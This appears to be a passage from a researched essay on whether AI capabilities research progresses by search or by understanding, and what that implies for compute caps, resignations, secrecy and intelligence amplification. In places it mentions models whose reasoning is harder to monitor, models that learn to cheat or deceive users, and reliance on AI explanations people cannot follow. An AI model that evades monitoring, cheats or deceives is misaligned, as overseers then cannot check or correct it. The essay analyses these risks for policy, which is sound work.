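If AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress just by trying many ideas, public records of that progress should have started to improve faster. In its August note, METR looked for signs of acceleration in several fields. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found this hard to measure. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including the NanoGPT speedrun,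 a chess program and the number of operations theoretically needed to multiply matrices.

METR calls this a puzzle and suggests several possible reasons. People may have spent much more on using AI to look for security flaws, or AI may be better suited to that work. AI companies may also be keeping their improvements secret, which would fit with OpenAI's pretraining loss recently improving faster. Another possible reason is that finding one more flaw in a large program is usually easier than beating a record that experts have spent years improving. Capabilities research resembles both tasks, since researchers have hardly touched some parts of a training system and have worked on others for years.

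*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that how much AI helps research depends on whether the values of similar ideas are related. If they are unrelated, thought can't replace testing, and AI that only thinks won't help. If there is a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal by finding it. The success of scaling laws and μP is evidence that training has structure. Agents that found more of it would need fewer trials, so their work would rely less on search and more on understanding. They could also leave behind a complete record of thousands of failed experiments, which theorists have rarely had.

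### If the best researcher is a model

If an AI system became better than any person at finding explanations, its owner could run a thousand copies the same day, which no company can do with its best theorist. Progress might then depend entirely on understanding but very little on exceptional people.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as one good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. By that definition, such a system would end the dependence on top human researchers. All the forecasters think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

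Their main reason is METR's study of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
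| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on METR's study of one company, which outsiders can't fully check. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

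Their full model implies that, in the typical case matching METR's figure, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But the best model tested on TASTE in August scored well below an experienced researcher. The unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally may be better judges than Fable 5, or the speed-up may come from running experiments faster, with little improvement in taste. METR found that AI was helping mostly as an assistant rather than working fully autonomously, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. According to McCandlish's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

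Even with superhuman AI researchers, running more copies of a model would not substitute for having a better one. Copies of the same model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. Cunningham and Shetty argue that two of today's agents are worth less than two people because the agents find the same improvements. If that remains true, a company with a slightly better model could find explanations that a rival would miss, no matter how many copies of its own model the rival ran. Progress would still depend on the ability of the best researcher, in this case a model, as the conditional claim predicts.

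Until then, the best people may matter more than they do now. Agents that run experiments well but choose them badly multiply the effect of whoever directs them. If one researcher supervises 16 agents, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did at times in October, that person's choice of direction, good or bad, affects the work of all 16.

### Would people understand what AI discovers?

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of 2026, and that people would understand few of the answers. METR quotes this as an extreme view. Still, a proof checker can already confirm a theorem whose proof no person has read, so people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

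In capabilities research too, progress could be driven by understanding that no person has. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts the loss of 50 unusual training runs before anyone starts them, and writes an explanation of how it did so. Its owner would have good reason to follow its advice about the 51st, even if no employee could follow the reasoning. Another AI system could apply the explanation to a new design, so this would count as understanding-driven progress.

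Depending on an explanation that people can't follow would be risky. Batch normalisation worked even though its inventors' main explanation was probably wrong, and other researchers found this out by designing experiments to test the specific cause the inventors had proposed. People can't easily design such experiments for an explanation they can't follow. They could ask a second AI system to do it, but if it came from the same developer, it might share the first one's mistakes. Without such experiments, they would learn where the explanation stops working only when a prediction fails, perhaps during a very expensive training run.

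AI systems might also produce explanations that people can follow, if someone asks for them. Yang, Simon and Bernstein found a much shorter derivation of the rules of μP once the rules were known, and a model could look for similar shortcuts. But a company whose AI system already predicts training runs accurately gains little commercially from paying for an explanation its staff can follow. And some facts about networks may have no short explanation. Ameisen's team often needed hundreds of features to show how a model chose a single word.

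## What the answer means for efforts to slow or steer AI

Some people who want AI to develop more slowly or more safely would limit computing power. Others keep certain ideas secret, ask researchers to quit, or hope to make people more intelligent. How well each approach would work depends partly on whether capabilities research is driven by search or by understanding.

### Limits on computing power

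A government could limit how many chips a company has or how large its biggest training run may be. A limit on chips slows search, because a company that loses half its chips can run only half as many trials. It also slows understanding-driven research, but that research starts out finding improvements at a much higher rate. If an explanation cuts the trials needed per improvement from 200 to 10, a company that has the explanation and half as many chips as a rival without it still finds ten times as many improvements.

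A cap on the size of training runs would still allow small experiments, and better methods could gradually make the cap useless. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run at the cap five years from now would produce the same capability as a run of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The proposal therefore also calls for restrictions on AI research, though it describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea.

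Forethought argues that the cap would work for longer than this. Much of the past gain came from the transformer and other improvements whose benefits grew because companies kept buying chips. The estimates by Gundlach's team imply that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The compute needed for a given loss would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. At the slower rate, a run at the cap would in five years match one of about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, a tenth of the earlier figure. Even the slower rate may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which companies have already made. If the cap would work for longer, a government has less need to ban research as well.

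These figures have weaknesses, most of which Forethought acknowledges. They cover only pretraining loss, and the rate would be different at another level of compute (the proposed cap is a million times higher than 10<sup>18</sup>). Reasoning training probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this well. The figures also describe a period when researchers mostly worked by search. A theory that showed them how to get more from runs below the cap could bring faster progress than the historical record suggests.

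Forethought is more pessimistic about the opposite policy, letting training runs grow while slowing algorithmic progress. A plan called *AI 2040* would do this, with runs growing from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>32</sup> by 2035. But scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger. In a small test, a promising new design can easily lose to a standard recipe that people have spent years tuning. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. By 2026, a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and whoever tried it would easily notice the difference. Larger runs also make some methods worthwhile for the first time. Researchers would therefore need less taste to find improvements, and a government would have more trouble stopping them.

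This argument applies mostly to search, where researchers find improvements by trying them. If a theory could predict which designs gain most from extra compute, researchers could identify those designs while compute was capped and use them as soon as the cap ended. Forethought points out that an improvement that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain at a larger scale. A cap could therefore delay progress for years, only for progress to jump suddenly once the cap ended.

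Compute limits would be least effective against theoretical research. Benson-Tilsen notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that inspectors can detect a large data centre by its chips, energy use and heat, whereas blue-sky, or Blue, research leaves few traces and would be hard to define in law. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence could be trained on one gaming card, no practical limit on compute would prevent it. But Benson-Tilsen also thinks that social disapproval has little effect on Red research because it pays so well, and that the few large companies behind it can lobby effectively. Disapproval might work better on theorists, who have less money at stake.

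Regulators could avoid part of this problem by limiting results instead of compute. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested the perplexity of its base models could help pace AI development. Perplexity falls whether a company improves its models by buying chips, running more trials or finding an explanation. But it doesn't capture most of the gain from reasoning training, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the company's models. Governments have also restricted finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Such restrictions don't depend on how researchers found their methods, but they come after the model exists. In a July 2026 letter that Fortune describes, AI company employees said the world still lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately across the frontier.

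### When researchers leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers at these companies to quit. He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. He wants people to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but he says it lacks time and people.

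How much this would slow a company depends on who leaves. If 50 of its 1,000 researchers quit, more or less at random, progress falls by about 3% in the equation that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt. But if the company's progress depends on explanations that only five of those researchers can find, there is a 77% chance that none of the five is among the 50, and its progress would hardly slow. Otherwise it could lose a fifth of its discoveries or more. Persuading one of those five to leave would slow the company more than persuading 50 of the others. Bengio's appeal would therefore slow an understanding-driven company substantially only if some of its best capabilities researchers were also worried about safety. If mainly safety researchers left, capabilities research would continue with fewer people checking it.

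The main objection is that people who leave an AI company lose their influence inside it. Bengio himself grants that employees have vastly more information and resources than the public. Scott Alexander developed the objection in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is that careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe, which they can do only if they employ people who care about safety. Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

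Mowshowitz replies that it isn't clear whether a few more resignations would hurt the careful companies' chances, but that public resignations do raise awareness. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the strategy itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that companies that build dangerous AI quickly so they can make it safe before rivals catch up are, in practice, doing the same thing as people who openly want to dominate.

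If a few researchers are hard to replace, they have more influence both by leaving and by staying and threatening to leave. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on Alexander's blog, calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable" and expects a company to negotiate if a dozen top ones threaten to walk out. Its example is looped transformers, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. If organised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to build one, neither company would have to fear that the other would go ahead, though Meta or DeepSeek still could. The post warns that this bargaining power may not last, since AI could start to make the researchers obsolete as soon as next year. Agents can take over search more easily than explanation, so the people who find explanations would probably keep their bargaining power longest.

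A company could also stop some of its own work without losing its staff. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause capabilities research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't pause too. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or stop small-scale capabilities research as well. Stopping only the frontier runs would slow progress considerably as long as many improvements show their value only in large runs. If theorists could find the next improvement with small experiments, the company would need to stop those too.

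Some resignations matter for reasons unrelated to the researcher's ability. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was little known when he resigned in September 2026. His post about it drew more than 170 million views and brought AI risk into mainstream politics, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies also fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. That fear gives a resignation some force even when the company can easily fill the job. Former employees may also be useful outside the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, where he will help evaluate the companies' systems.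 In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) thinks the safety field has too few people in such roles because money and status draw them towards the companies.

### Keeping ideas secret

An employee who moves to a rival can easily take an explanation along. The main rules of μP, for example, fit in a four-row table that someone could memorise. A data pipeline is much harder to copy from memory, because it contains collections of text, trained filters, material written by experts and a lot of code. Even a rival with a full description of one would have to rebuild it. So a lead that comes from data is easier to keep than one that comes from an explanation.

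A leaked explanation also helps a rival more than a leaked result. If a rival learns that a change works, it avoids the 200 or so trials it would have needed to find that change. If it also learns why the change works, it may need only 10 trials, instead of about 200, for each later success. Most deep learning theory is public today, but companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing it if it began to produce large gains.

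Even a hint can be valuable to rivals, since it shows them where to look. According to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of leaking information about its experiments with looped transformers, but the accusations now seem to be false. Secrecy is especially hard on safety researchers, because they would want to warn outsiders about a design that is harder to monitor.

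Secrecy delays rivals less when they have plenty of compute. By Forethought's reasoning, developers whose training runs keep growing will find it easier to rediscover methods that depend on scale, even with moderate research taste. Secrecy and compute limits therefore support each other, since a rival with few chips may test the right design and see no benefit, while one with a large cluster would see a big benefit. But if an explanation of how to train a capable model on one graphics card leaked, limits on large clusters would no longer help.

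### Making people more intelligent

Human intelligence amplification means any method of making living or future people more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen expects the most feasible method to be reprogenetics, which means influencing the genes that children inherit. One estimate in the discussion of his second essay is that $200 million to $1 billion could make this technically possible within 5 to 10 years, after which the children would have to grow up. If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, amplification would come too late to affect the outcome unless governments or companies held AI back for decades.

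In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification would reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He says hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if people were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. More intelligent people could cure diseases and create wealth without AI, which would weaken the main arguments for building it. If everyone had access to amplification, the majority who don't want dangerous AI would get better at restraining the few who build it. More intelligent researchers might also recognise the danger sooner. Today's AI researchers would find it harder to continue if there were many people clearly more capable than them, and nearly all of those people called the work too dangerous.

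His second essay lists possible reasons to fear the opposite. Very intelligent people may be drawn to AI research because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. Regulation would speed up less than research, because it depends on patiently explaining the danger to people already alive, few of whom would benefit from amplification, and giving them time to take it in. Even if alignment and capabilities research sped up equally, dangerous AI could arrive before anyone knew how to align it. The first large group of amplified people might form a close community and make the same mistakes. They might also be more capable without being wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength. A commenter adds that several million people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk.

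Benson-Tilsen's list includes the argument that alignment gains mainly from additional people of extreme ability, while capabilities research also gains from additional people of moderate ability. This bears directly on the difference between search and understanding. In the threshold model used earlier, suppose that alignment requires ability three standard deviations above the mean and capabilities research requires one. If everyone's ability rises by half a standard deviation, the number of people who can do alignment grows 4.6-fold, and the number who can do capabilities research grows 1.9-fold. Alignment gains proportionally more, but most of the additional people can do only capabilities research.

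If capabilities research turned to explanations that only extremely able people could find, its threshold would rise to three as well. Both groups would then grow 4.6-fold, and alignment would lose its relative advantage. The most able people's choice of where to work would matter more. Suppose amplification produces 100 more of them and 80 join capabilities teams because the pay is better. While those teams work by search, the 80 mostly do what a larger number of ordinary researchers could have done, but once the teams depend on explanations, the 80 may find things that nobody else would have found. A method that made a few people extremely intelligent would therefore become riskier, even though it would seem to be what alignment needs.

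The change would be smaller if explanations spread easily, because capabilities research would still benefit from having more moderately able engineers. Such engineers can already use μP, for example. The 4.6-fold figure for alignment is also too high if Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment depends heavily on traits less closely tied to IQ, such as patience and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas.

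### Explanations that also make systems safer

A shift to understanding might help safety more than capabilities, since capabilities research has managed well enough without it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, called alignment a science problem in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He said the obstacle is that people don't know how to do it, not a lack of effort or resources. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point with an analogy to nuclear power. It is much easier to pile up material that melts down than to build a reactor that gets hot, stays intact and produces usable energy, because the reactor requires more knowledge.

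Whether a new explanation helps with capabilities, safety or both depends largely on what it explains. Developers can't use a rule for setting learning rates to predict whether the finished model will deceive its users. A theory that predicted which abilities and habits a model would pick up from its training data would help with both. Developers could use it to choose the data that taught the most and remove the data that taught the model to cheat. Measurements like those Nanda's team made on its small network might reveal a dangerous ability in a large model before ordinary tests did, but they might also help a company decide which training run should get more chips.

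Better explanations could also make alignment research depend less on people with rare talent. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers make slow progress because the most important problems don't appear in today's systems and the concepts for thinking about them don't exist yet. If someone explained how networks acquire goals, researchers could test the explanation on current models, correct it and divide the remaining work among more people. Groups with few chips, such as universities and nonprofits, could contribute more to this work than to research that depends on large experiments.

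A company would probably first use such an explanation to improve its next model, because customers pay for capability and rivals might soon find the same explanation. The safety uses could take longer, especially if they required new tests or a different way of training. During a pause like the one Irving proposes, the same researchers could work on the safety uses before the company started its next large training run.
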